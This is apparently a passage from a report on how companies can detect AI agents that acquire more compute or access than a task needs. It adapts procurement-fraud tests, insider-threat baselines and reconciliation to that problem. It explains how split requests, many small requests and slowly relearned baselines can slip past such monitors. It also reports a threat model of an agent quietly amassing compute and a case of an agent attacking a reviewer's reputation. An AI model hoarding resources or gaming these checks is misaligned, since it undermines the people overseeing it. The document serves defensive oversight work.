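The simplest way to find a split purchase is to add the pieces together. For each new request, a program adds up everything the same requester has asked for in the past 14 days, then does the same for the supplier and for the stated purpose. It flags any total that exceeds the approval limit when no single request does. Because the 14-day window moves forward every day, it can group orders that monthly totals would separate, such as one on January 31 and another on February 1.

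This would have worked quickly at Yale. On August 24, 2021, Petrone ordered about $144,000 of tablets, split into purchase orders under her $10,000 limit, according to the New Haven Independent's report on an FBI agent's affidavit. That required at least 15 orders, which a one-day window would have been enough to connect. Between May 27 and August 19 of that year, she ordered about $2.1 million of computer equipment, an average of roughly $350,000 every two weeks, or 35 times her limit. She estimated that about 90% of her computer purchases were fraudulent, so some of these orders may have been legitimate.

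Companies should keep several totals, each grouping requests differently, because a single grouping can miss related orders. If the program had combined only orders with the same requester, supplier and purpose, the studies Petrone invented would have split her orders into many small totals. A total under her name would have missed the orders her staff placed. A total for the whole department, or for all tablets, would have included all of these orders. For compute, a total by supplier may not help much, because a company's own computing center supplies every agent.

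In the invented data-cleaning project, an agent files 30 requests for 900 GPU-hours in 13 weeks (91 days), each below an approval limit of 1,000. The average two-week total is

30 × 900 × 14 ÷ 91 ≈ 4,150 GPU-hours,

which is more than four times the limit. Since requests come whole, any particular two weeks will contain four or five of them, for a total of 3,600 or 4,500. The program would flag the second request, about three days into the quarter, when the total reaches 1,800. The agent doesn't exceed the project's estimated need until the 14th.

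This early warning is useful, but it isn't evidence that an agent acquired more than it needed. The project needs 12,000 GPU-hours over the quarter, or about 1,850 every two weeks, so the program would also flag an agent that requested exactly the right amount in small pieces. A flag means only that the spending has reached a level that a second approver would normally see.

A company can use the same total as a preventive control by using it to determine who must approve the next request. If the company followed this rule literally, 29 of the agent's 30 requests would go to the second approver. It would be better for the second approver to set one budget for the task after the first flag, and to review later requests only if they exceed it.

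Rolling totals also flag people who have several separate needs, such as a manager who orders three laptops for three people hired in the same week. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019), a study of US federal purchasing, quotes a rule against dividing a requirement "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures", the lighter process for smaller contracts. Whether someone has broken this rule depends on why they divided the order, which a total cannot show.

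One way to reduce false alarms is to combine only similar requests. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, did this with about 120,000 contracts from Colombia's national government. They treated contracts as pieces of one purchase if the same buyer offered them within seven days, they were of the same type, their durations differed by less than seven days, and their estimated values were within 30% of each other. They call the method naive because it assumes that the pieces look alike and come close together. The 30 requests fit both assumptions, since they are identical in size and about three days apart, but so do many legitimate scheduled software jobs.

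### Testing for a pile-up below a limit

Another approach is to look at the sizes of requests. If people adjust requests to stay below a limit, an unusually large number will fall just under it and unusually few just above.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, looked for this in Czech public purchasing. Before July 2006, officials had to let any company compete for a contract. A reform then introduced limits below which they could invite bidders of their choice, as long as they invited at least five. Officials estimated each contract's value themselves, before the bidding, and that estimate determined which rules applied. The economists' data covered more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, sets out the test in detail:

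1. Sort the contracts by how far their estimated value is from the limit, in bands of 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500).
2. Set aside the bands within 750,000 crowns below the limit, and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Use the curve to predict how many contracts the missing bands would normally contain, and subtract this from the actual number.
4. Compare the result with the period before the limit existed.

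The last step deals with contracts that cluster at a certain value for reasons unrelated to the limit. Construction contracts showed no statistically clear pile-up at the limit in 2005 or 2006, but they showed a large one every year from 2007. The pile-up stayed at the limit even as construction prices rose, which suggests that officials were responding to the rule rather than happening to need many projects of that size.

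These are the draft's results, which may differ a little from the published ones:

| | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra contracts just below the limit | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| Extra contracts, as a multiple of the number expected in one band | 9.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rise in the share won by firms with hidden owners (percentage points) | 2.9 | 1.3 | No clear change |
| Additional price when such a firm won (points, relative to the estimated value) | 8.9 | 6.3 | No clear difference |

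The 1,364 extra contracts are about 11% of those that officials awarded through the new procedure. For construction, the increase of 2.9 points roughly tripled the chance that a firm with hidden owners won. Higher prices could reflect better work, but hidden ownership gives a firm no obvious reason to do better work. The economists reasonably see this as a sign of favoritism, though they can't rule out that officials placed some contracts below the limit for good reasons. The test can't identify those contracts because it only estimates how many are out of place.

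A single agent's requests are too few for fitting a curve, but a simpler calculation is possible. Suppose that a tenth of ordinary requests are for between 850 and 999 GPU-hours. If someone chose each size independently, the chance that all 30 of the agent's requests would fall in that range is

0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰,

or one in a million trillion trillion. Far fewer would still be suspicious. The chance of ten or more out of 30 is only about 1 in 2,200.

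This calculation is flawed because it assumes that the size of each request was chosen independently. The project lead may have chosen 900 once and written it into the agent's instructions, and the agent then repeated it 30 times. In that case there was only one choice, with a one in ten chance of falling in that range. The tiny probability rules out 30 separate, ordinary decisions about size, but we can't tell from it whether the one decision behind them was honest. Agents repeat fixed settings more consistently than people do, so extreme results like this one will probably be common and often harmless.

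Requests can pile up near a limit for other innocent reasons. A standard job might use 90 GPUs for ten hours, or a common piece of equipment might cost slightly less than the limit. People also tend to choose round numbers. Carril found spikes in US contracts at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000, so some of the contracts at a $100,000 limit would have been for that amount even without the limit.

A requester may also have trimmed a request to fit under the limit. In an example from Ivars and Olave Cruz, a Colombian official expects a purchase to cost $7,250, slightly above a limit of $7,112. The official can lower the estimate to $6,900 or split the purchase into two of $4,000. Both choices put more contracts below the limit, but only splitting increases the total number of contracts. At the lower of the two Colombian limits they studied, the number of contracts missing above the limit roughly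 matched the surplus below it, which suggests that trimming was more common there. They found no clear harm to competition or prices. Similarly, an agent that cuts a request from 1,050 GPU-hours to 990 may be saving compute.

To judge whether a pile-up is unusual, a company needs to know what request sizes would look like without the limit. It can use requests from before the limit existed, as in the Czech study, or from similar teams with a different limit, as Ivars and Olave Cruz did. The teams need to be closely comparable. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found pile-ups in Italian public works in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones.

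### Matching suppliers to staff

Auditors can look for a personal connection between the buyer and the seller. They take the bank accounts, addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers in the supplier file, put them into a common format and search for the same details in the staff file. Someone then has to look into each match, because a supplier may share an address with an employee who declared the connection years ago.

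This method assumes that the money goes to a supplier with recorded ties to an employee. It would probably have failed at Yale, where the suppliers were genuine and Petrone's company received its money from the reseller, not from Yale. It would also have worked poorly in the Czech Republic, where some companies issued shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, with no register of owners. During the study period, 277 companies with untraceable owners won about 1,200 public contracts. The country banned these shares from 2014.

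An agent has no home address or salary account to match against supplier records. A company can instead compare those records with the details of the agent's sponsor, which might reveal a person using an agent to send money to their own business. It can also check who controls any accounts the agent opens with outside services. But if an agent builds up a surplus of the company's own compute, there is no supplier to investigate.

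### When a limit is too low

A pile-up of requests at an approval limit may be a sign that the limit itself is causing trouble. Carril studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. The government raised the limit for its simplified process from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011. For a year there were spikes at both values, and then the pile-up moved to the new limit.

Splitting explained little of this. The pattern was almost the same when Carril looked only at cases where an office had one transaction with a given firm that year. Carril also estimates that raising the limit led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year and over $500 million more in annual spending, whereas a drop in splitting would have reduced the number of contracts. Offices had apparently been shrinking some purchases and abandoning others to avoid the longer process.

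Once contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 qualified for the lighter rules, their cost overruns also fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%, and their delays fell by almost six days, or 7%. According to Carril's model, the full process cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials who shared the government's aims handled about 82% of purchases. The best limit under the model is about $345,000 in 2019 dollars, but this figure is rough because it lies well outside the range of contracts used to estimate the model.

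These measures show how smoothly a contract ran, not whether the office needed what it bought. The 4,000 additional contracts could include both useful purchases that paperwork had prevented and unnecessary ones that it had rightly discouraged. But giving officials more freedom doesn't necessarily lead to much more corruption. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) found that a large increase in discretionary procedures in Italy led to only a minimal increase in auctions won by firms under investigation for corruption.

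The Czech and American results differ but are compatible. In Carril's model, the best limit depends on how many officials would misuse their freedom, so a country with more such officials should set a lower limit. The model also assumes that each contract has a fixed paperwork cost, while the potential waste grows with the contract's size, so checking a small purchase thoroughly costs more than it is likely to save.

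That reasoning works for an AI agent only if each request can do limited harm and the agent doesn't file very many. If it can file hundreds, a low limit on each one mostly adds delay without preventing a large total. A company would probably do better with a fairly generous limit on single requests and a firm limit on the total.

### Agents that make many small requests

All of this evidence comes from people, who have reasons to make few requests. Each request takes time to write, and a long series looks odd. For software, small requests may be the normal way to work. An agent might ask for ten GPU-hours whenever it starts a job, and after 2,700 jobs it would have received the same 27,000 GPU-hours as the agent in the example. These requests would all be far below the limit of 1,000, so a pile-up test would not detect them. The rolling two-week total would still average about 4,150 GPU-hours.

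Pile-up tests can still find an agent that fits its requests to a limit. One version of the test is much easier with an agent than with Petrone's year of purchasing, because the agent's work can be repeated under a different limit. A company can give the same task to test copies of the agent, some with an approval limit of 1,000 GPU-hours and others with a limit of 2,000. If the copies with the higher limit make fewer, larger requests for the same total, the agent is probably just avoiding the slower approval. If they also ask for more in total, the agent seems to be requesting what it can get instead of what it needs. Each version would need several runs, because an agent may not behave the same way twice.

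Rolling totals transfer better, but they depend on reliable records of who made each request and what it was for. A total by purpose can connect requests that copies of an agent file under separate names, but only if the forms describe the purpose consistently. Without meaning to mislead, an agent writing in free text may put "cleaning customer records" on one form and "removing duplicate entries" on the next, and a program could count these as two purposes.

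Task codes are more reliable if the agent has to choose from a list that it can't edit. A manager adds a code when assigning a task and closes it when the work is done, and the request system rejects forms that don't have an open code. This would have made Petrone's invented studies harder to use, because someone else would have had to put each one on the list. An agent could still charge work to the wrong open task, but the hours would appear in that task's total, where the person in charge of the task could question them.

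## Comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline

Rolling totals and pile-up tests detect patterns that someone has thought of in advance. A company can also record what an agent normally does and look for any departure from it. Security teams developed this approach for insider threats, meaning harm done by someone with authorized access, such as an employee who logs in with their own password and copies designs they are allowed to read. Like an agent that makes a formally valid request, the employee may not have broken any rule.

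### How insider-threat systems work

Most systems follow the same steps. Software logs what people do on their computers. A program reduces the logs to counts and ratios and works out a baseline of what is normal for each person and for a peer group, such as their department. The program then scores each day or week by how far the person's activity departs from the baseline, and an analyst investigates the highest scores.

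*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a system called PRODIGAL on records from a real company. Monitoring software had recorded the logins, file use, emails, printing and web visits of about 5,500 people, at roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. The researchers turned these logs into more than 100 measures, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives.

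The trial compared each measure with several baselines. Comparing a day with the same person's other days reveals unusual days. Comparing it with everyone else's activity on that date corrects for company-wide changes, such as an end-of-quarter rush. Comparing it with a peer group reveals people who differ from their colleagues, even if they do so every day. In this trial, ranking each day against the person's other days gave the best results.

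One of the stronger detectors, RPAD, detected unusual combinations of measures. It created artificial days by drawing each measure separately from the real data, which gave realistic values in often unrealistic combinations. It then learned to tell real days from artificial ones, and gave high scores to real days that resembled the artificial ones.

### The PRODIGAL trial

An independent team planted simulated insiders in the data without telling the researchers what to look for. In the main scenario, three employees conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm. The planted activity covered 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day) in September and 44 in October. Overall, about 0.08% of user-days contained planted activity. The researchers treated all other activity as innocent without anyone checking it, which is reasonable because real insiders are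 rare.

The best detector had an AUC of 0.979. This means that if someone picked one planted user-day and one ordinary user-day at random, the detector would rank the planted one higher about 98% of the time. That sounds nearly perfect, but an analyst has time to read only the top of the list. The September results for two detectors show how much this matters:

| Detector | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
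|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, compared with the person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for leaders of small groups stealing files | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst who investigated 500 user-days would have found three of the 98 planted days with RPAD and 43 with the other detector, which had a much lower AUC. That detector was built for a particular kind of theft and ignored 33 planted days that didn't fit its assumptions. RPAD eventually found more planted days, but an analyst would have had to read about 70 user-days for each one found.

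Another detector scored each user's activity over a whole month and placed all six of October's planted insiders in the top 5% of users, or about 275 people in a company of 5,500. Senator and colleagues called the results encouraging but said the system wasn't ready for deployment. In a follow-up, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues extended the work to eight months of data and detected a large variety of scenarios that the developers had not anticipated.

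The insiders in the 2013 trial stole files or tried to avoid monitoring. None of them built up a surplus of something they were allowed to request, so the trial is better evidence about an analyst's workload than about the chance of catching excess acquisition.

### What synthetic data can test

Few companies let outsiders study their employees' emails, so much of the research uses synthetic data. The standard source is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes a program that generates such data. It simulates employees with friends, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction, and produces the logs their activity would leave. In one planted scenario, an employee becomes dissatisfied and less punctual after layoffs in their group, then uploads company documents to Dropbox.

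*Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one version of the dataset, which covers 1,000 employees and 32,770,222 activities over 18 months. Only 7,316 of the activities, about one in 4,500, are abnormal.

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings ad hoc. Their logs were also much cleaner than real ones. They warn that synthetic data can show whether a system finds the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most, but not whether those users are more likely to be malicious. Similarly, a detector trained to flag unpunctual employees may only be picking up a rule in the program that generated the data.

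High scores on CERT should therefore be treated with some caution. *Chimera* (2025) uses language-model agents to simulate employees and 15 kinds of insider attack. According to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on its data, compared with 0.99 on CERT. (F1 combines the share of bad cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Near-perfect results on one simulation evidently don't carry over to another. Chimera's data is synthetic too, so 0.83 isn't an estimate of performance in a real company.

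Some recent tests on CERT are also less informative than their headline numbers suggest. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms from 79.72 a day to 6.32, but mistakenly describes CERT as a real company's data. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) used only ten users, randomly selected from the 2,000 in its version of the dataset. Ten is too few to learn how often a detector would flag innocent employees. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that CERT predates language models and contains no chat threads or project tickets. CERT's logs cover email, files, web visits, logins and devices, so a good score is little evidence of how a detector would handle requests for compute.

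### Tests on AI agents' logs

Research on the logs of AI agents is newer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of which detect abnormal behavior. Two of the nine learn what is normal from earlier runs, using features such as the order of actions and the flow of data. Another treats repeated calls with nearly the same content as a fixed sign that an agent may be stuck in a loop. The other six use language models to judge an agent's log against its task or a set of safety requirements.

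The loop detector could help detect excess acquisition, because an agent that keeps repeating the same steps wastes compute, and detecting the repetition doesn't require a history of the agent's behaviour. However, all nine methods judge a single run or part of one, so they could miss a small surplus that recurs in every run, just as a per-task count could.

*TraceAegis* (2025) classifies a run as normal or abnormal using only the agent's tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order. A company can record these calls at a network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which helps when a vendor keeps those confidential. If the agent files its requests for resources through a tool, the records will include them.

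No one seems to have published a trial like PRODIGAL for AI agents, in which thousands of agents do real work, with a few planted cases of surplus. Until someone runs one, companies will have to use other evidence to estimate how many alarms to expect.

### When bad cases are rare

Some arithmetic shows how strongly the rarity of bad cases affects a detector. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 agent-weeks, an agent-week being one agent's activity in one week, and 10 of them are truly bad. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly bad before anyone applies a test, is 0.1%. If the detector catches 90% of the bad weeks and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces

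10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms, and

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false positives, or innocent cases that the detector flags.

Only 9 of about 109 alarms, or 8%, are correct. Catching all ten bad weeks would raise this to 9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that when computer break-ins are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. His example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other records, it raises about 10 false alarms a day, and two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

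Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring alarms well before that point. There were no experiments on security staff, but research on people running power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

The number of alarms matters as well as their accuracy. If 200 agents produce the 10,000 agent-weeks over 50 weeks, the company gets about two alarms a week, and someone can investigate both properly. If 10,000 agents produce them in one week, the company gets all 109 alarms in that week. At half an hour each, they take about 54 hours to investigate, or six hours for each bad case found. This may be worthwhile if a bad case is expensive.

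A second check can increase the share of alarms that are correct, and Senator and colleagues designed PRODIGAL as the first of several stages. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about 45% are correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, so the second should use different evidence. Calling the project lead would be better than running another program on the same logs.

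The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption. The SysAdmin rate for power-seeking was higher, at 1.43%, but it came from a sandbox. Surpluses from all causes are probably far more common, judging by the specialists' estimate that over a fifth of access rights are excessive. If a fifth of the 10,000 agent-weeks involved a surplus, the same detector would produce 1,800 true alarms and 80 false ones.

But a detector that relies on a baseline probably couldn't do so well in that company, because when a fifth of agents hold too much, doing so isn't unusual. A baseline is best at revealing rare behaviour, but when the behaviour is rare, most of the detector's alarms are likely to be false.

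### Growth too slow to stand out

A common rule flags any week in which use is more than three standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies.) Suppose an agent averages 100 GPU-hours a week with a standard deviation of 10, so the limit is 130. If it starts using 115 every week, it never reaches the limit, but over a year it uses 780 GPU-hours more than before.

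A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses until they become large enough to notice. Each week, a program calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − mean − k),

where x(t) is that week's use, S(t − 1) is the previous week's sum, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so an agent can't save up credit from quiet weeks.

With a mean of 100 and k = 5, a week at 115 adds 115 − 100 − 5 = 10 to the sum. If the agent stays at 115 and the alarm goes off above 40, the sum reaches 40 in the fourth week and triggers the alarm in the fifth, at 50. An agent that stays at 105 adds nothing to the sum and never triggers the alarm, so k determines how much steady excess the company tolerates.

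Real use fluctuates, so even the simple limit can eventually detect a rise in average use from 100 to 115. If weekly use follows a bell curve around 115 with the same standard deviation, it has about a 7% chance of exceeding 130 in any week, so the simple limit takes 15 weeks on average to raise an alarm. The cumulative-sum test still takes about five, but it raises more false alarms. For an agent whose use varies around 100, it raises one about every 340 weeks, compared with one every 740 for the simple limit. A company with 1,000 such agents would get about three false alarms a week from the cumulative-sum test.

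All of this assumes that the baseline stays where it was. Many systems keep relearning it so that it remains up to date. Suppose that after each week, the program moves the mean a fifth of the way toward the latest figure. With steady use of 115, the results are:

| Week | Sum with fixed mean of 100 | Relearned mean | Sum with relearned mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 103.0 | 17.0 |
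| 3 | 30 | 105.4 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 107.3 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 50 (alarm) | 108.9 | 25.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 110.1 | 25.3 |

The sum starts to fall in the sixth week, before it reaches 40, because the relearned mean has risen towards the agent's use. 115 then becomes the new baseline. Gradual growth can also go undetected. If use rises by one GPU-hour every week, the test with a fixed mean raises an alarm in week 14, but the test with the relearned mean never does, even though use reaches 152 after a year.

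Axelsson warned that an attacker could teach a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls a similar problem "baseline normalisation" and notes that many automated agents work quietly and steadily for long periods. The baseline can shift without any intent on the agent's part, because it adapts in the same way to an honest project that keeps growing.

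The simplest remedy is to set the baseline when a person assigns the task, and to change it only when a person decides the task has changed. This will cause some unnecessary alarms as legitimate work grows, but each one gives someone a reason to ask whether the growth is justified.

A fixed baseline still fails if the agent asked for too much from the start. The agent in the invented data-cleaning project receives about 2,080 GPU-hours a week throughout the quarter, so a test based on its own history would not raise an alarm. If the company instead based the mean on the independent need estimate, 12,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 920 GPU-hours a week, the test would raise an alarm almost immediately. It would also flag an honest agent that does most of its work early, so the company should spread the estimate over the weeks according to the project's plan.

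### Doing far more than the task requires

Other behavior may reveal more than the amount of resources an agent uses. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and listed 12 observable traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They based the work on their two threat models, the power-seeking agent and the agent that an institution has deployed. In their scenario for the first, the agent gains extra compute inside an AI lab over several weeks by filing requests that look legitimate. In the second, the agent already has permission for everything it uses, so detection depends on recognizing that its behavior has departed from what people intended.

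Three of the 14 experts assessed the behavioral signs, and all three considered an agent's output a better guide than its working hours. One explained that human attackers do the minimum because their time and energy are limited. A person might disguise a single function, while an AI might disguise the entire codebase. Timing is easier to imitate, and an agent that works through a large task step by step may keep ordinary hours without trying to hide anything.

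The experts were considering how to distinguish an AI acting on its own from one under human direction. A company monitoring its own registered agents already knows they are software, so activity at three in the morning means very little. Doing far more than a task requires is much closer to excess acquisition. But recognizing this depends on knowing what the task requires, and some thoroughness is harmless or even welcome, such as running an extra test before changing a payment system.

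The interviewees disagreed about the value of general anomaly detection. An AI security engineer said of years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behavior automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats had worked better. An AI safety researcher still thought anomaly detection was the best available way to find threats nobody had seen before. The PRODIGAL results are compatible with both views, since the detector for a specific kind of theft did better near the top of the list, while the general detector eventually found more.

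Bollinger and colleagues also describe limits to comparing agents with human threats. Analysts can often infer a person's goals from money, ideology or past behavior, but an agent with a badly specified objective may act in ways that fit no familiar motive. In one case they discuss, an agent told to get its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it. Agents can also act faster and for longer than people, and one was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours straight. Even developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, so an analyst may mistake harmless optimization for malice or overlook a harmful pattern.

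These problems are less severe for an agent inside a company than for one that has escaped, because investigators know its assignment, its access and the people it works for. However, an agent that asks for too much may have done so since its first day, leaving no period of better behaviour for comparison. Human insiders often change their behaviour, as the employee in the CERT scenario did after the layoffs, and colleagues may notice warning signs.

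Bollinger and colleagues did the research in twelve weeks and describe their framework as exploratory. They could not validate it against real incidents because, they say, there were no confirmed cases of the kind they were studying. They ranked the signs by informed judgment, and nobody has measured how often each one would reveal a surplus.

### Model updates and identical copies

A person's habits usually change gradually, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. If the company keeps the old baseline, the new model may trigger an alarm simply by working differently. If it starts a new baseline, it has nothing to compare the agent with until it has collected enough history. For example, a company that needs eight weeks of history and updates its model every 13 weeks would lack a usable baseline about 62% of the time.

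Running many copies of an agent causes a different problem. Suppose 200 copies each use 100 GPU-hours a week, and an update raises this to 115. Comparing the copies with each other would show nothing unusual because they all changed together, even though their combined use rose by 3,000 GPU-hours a week. Comparing each copy with its own history could produce 200 alarms with a single cause. The company should group alarms by model version so that an analyst investigates the update once.

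Copies of an agent are also easier to compare with one another than employees are. Employees' jobs differ, so a difference in what they request is often innocent. If 200 copies work on similar tasks and one requests twice as much as the rest, that is a stronger sign that something is wrong. The copies also produce 200 agent-weeks of data every week, so a company can learn what is typical of a new version much sooner than it could from one agent.

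No published test appears to show how well baselines survive a change of model. Based on how they work, the likely results are:

| Baseline | After a model update | With many identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | Unreliable until the new version has a history | Works for each copy, but one cause can trigger many alarms |
| Other agents in the same week | Misses a change that affects all of them | Finds one unusual copy, but misses a habit they share |
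| The same tasks done by the old version | Survives if the company reruns a sample of tasks | Finds a shared habit if it began with the new version |
| An independent need estimate | Survives, unless the new version needs a different amount | Survives if someone adds up the copies' holdings |

Before updating an agent, a company can give the old and new versions the same 50 tasks and compare the resources they request. If the new version requests 30% more, a manager can decide whether better work justifies the increase before the company deploys hundreds of copies. This comparison would miss any excess that both versions request, so the company still needs an independent estimate of what at least some of the tasks require.

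For routine work, the most durable baseline is probably compute per unit of finished work. At 12 records a second per GPU, cleaning a million records takes about 23 GPU-hours, however many copies of the agent share the job. If the figure rises to 30 after an update, the new version may be working more carefully, or some of those hours may be going to something else.

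## Checking what was granted against what was needed and used

To find out whether an agent's extra hours went into better work or into something else, someone has to compare records of what was requested, granted, delivered and used. This comparison is called reconciliation. Unlike a behavioral baseline, it doesn't need a history of the agent, so it can work from the first day.

### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

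Most purchasing departments already reconcile records through the three-way match of order, delivery and invoice. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, give a small example with ten orders and 11 invoices. Five of the invoices match in full. The other six have these problems:

| Invoice | Amount billed | What the other records show |
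|---|---|---|
| 103, 105 and 106 | 2,090, 135 and 4,500 | Orders for the same amounts, but no delivery |
| 107 | 3,605 | An order for 7,210 |
| 109 | 120,052 | An order for 12,000 |
| 111 | 67 | No order |

Some of these could have innocent explanations. Invoice 107 is for exactly half the order, so the supplier may have sent the goods in two batches. Invoice 109 is ten times too high, and paying it without checking would cost the company an extra 108,052.

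None of the records show whether the company needed the goods. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) explains how each step of a purchase enters the accounts. The delivery adds to the company's assets, the invoice adds to its debts, and the payment clears the debt. A server that nobody needs therefore counts as an asset, and an external auditor who confirms the figure has done nothing wrong. Internal auditors also look at how efficiently the company works, so they have more reason to ask what the server is for.

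Companies don't always apply the full match. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, examined 10,000 order lines from a European financial services firm, where an employee could choose whether an order required a record of delivery. In 3,066 cases, the order went from approval to invoice to payment with no delivery on record, so almost a third of the lines had no third document to match. Many of these may have been for services, which involve no physical delivery.

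The match also relies largely on information that the people under audit entered. This matters for agents, which often buy services online. If an agent orders a cloud service and also confirms that the service is working, it has written two of the three records that the match compares.

### The same comparison for compute and access

The use of compute and the use of access rights leave similar records. A computing center's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, logs how long each job ran. An access control system can log each use of a permission.

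| | Purchase | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organization granted | Purchase order | Allocation of hours | Permission |
| What the requester received or used | Delivery record | Scheduler's job records | Log of each use |
| The third record | Supplier's invoice | Results of the work | Status of the task |
| What a mismatch can reveal | A bill for goods that never came | Hours that produced nothing | A permission that outlived its task |
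| What a match can hide | Goods nobody needed | Jobs nobody needed | A permission the task could have done without |

In the hypothetical data-cleaning project, all 30 requests could pass this comparison. The agent receives 900 GPU-hours, the scheduler records jobs that use 900, and the project produces a batch of cleaned data. The grant, the usage and the output match every time, but the agent still ends the quarter with more than twice what the project needs.

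### Calculating the excess

To detect that surplus, a company has to add an estimate of need to the comparison:

excess = granted − returned − need estimate.

For the data-cleaning agent, this gives

27,000 − 0 − 12,000 = 15,000 GPU-hours.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is off by 25% in either direction, the project needs between 9,000 and 15,000 GPU-hours, and the excess is between 12,000 and 18,000, which is at least as large as the original estimate. But if the agent held 13,500 GPU-hours, the calculated excess of 1,500 would be well within the error, and the company couldn't conclude anything. A company should therefore record a range with each estimate and act only when holdings exceed the top of the range.

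The calculation fails completely if the agent supplies the estimate. An agent that puts the need at 27,000 GPU-hours has an excess of

27,000 − 0 − 27,000 = 0.

This can happen without any dishonesty, since an agent that padded its requests will probably pad its estimate too.

Records of use help to divide the excess into two parts:

excess = (granted − returned − used) + (used − need estimate).

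Suppose the agent has used 20,000 of its 27,000 GPU-hours when the project ends. Of the 15,000 hours it was granted beyond the estimate, it has used 8,000 and has 7,000 left. The company can take back the 7,000 the same day, as NERSC does with projects' unused hours. It can't recover the 8,000, but it can ask for an explanation. The agent may have worked inefficiently or used the hours for something else, or the estimate may have been too low.

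The agent's use of 20,000 GPU-hours doesn't show that it needed them all. Treating that figure as the need would reduce the excess to 7,000 and leave out the hours the agent used beyond its need, which most require explanation.

A company can also do a similar calculation during the project. Suppose the agent has cleaned 60% of the records and has 9,000 unused GPU-hours. According to the original estimate, the remaining 40% will take 4,800 GPU-hours, so 4,200 could go back to the pool right away. The agent could ask for more if the remaining work turned out to be harder than estimated.

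### Where an independent estimate comes from

For routine work, the easiest way to estimate need is from past projects. Because the datasets differ in size, the company should compare GPU-hours per million records. At the earlier speed of 12 records a second per GPU, 12,000 GPU-hours is enough to clean about 518 million records. Suppose five earlier projects used 18, 21, 23, 27 and 33 GPU-hours per million records. At those rates, 518 million records would need about 9,300 to 17,100 GPU-hours. The agent's 27,000 GPU-hours is about 52 per million records, far more than the least efficient of the five projects used.

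Past use can include waste, especially if agents did the earlier work and nobody checked how much they requested. A trial run gives a second measurement that doesn't depend on past use. Someone other than the requester could clean 1% of the records on separate machines, which should take about 120 GPU-hours. If it takes 150, the full job will probably need about 15,000. The sample should be drawn from across the whole dataset, because the first 1% may be the easiest.

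An agent may know more about an unfamiliar job than any of its colleagues, so its input is worth using. It can supply figures such as the number of records and runs, as long as someone else checks them and the agent doesn't choose the final estimate.

The compute a research project needs is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how many experiments will fail. NERSC's records show that scientists' own forecasts can be far from what they use. If a reasonable range for a project is 4,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, the formula is no use, because an agent that holds 27,000 could have 23,000 too many or 13,000 too few.

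Checking a grant against need works better one stage at a time. A manager can't say what the whole project will need, but may be able to say that the next six experiments will take 500 GPU-hours each. The company grants 3,000 and reviews the results before deciding on the next stage. Granting compute in stages limits how much the agent can hold at once, though a slow decision between stages would leave the agent and the researchers waiting. It also doesn't show whether the six experiments were worth doing.

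### Following a request through its logs

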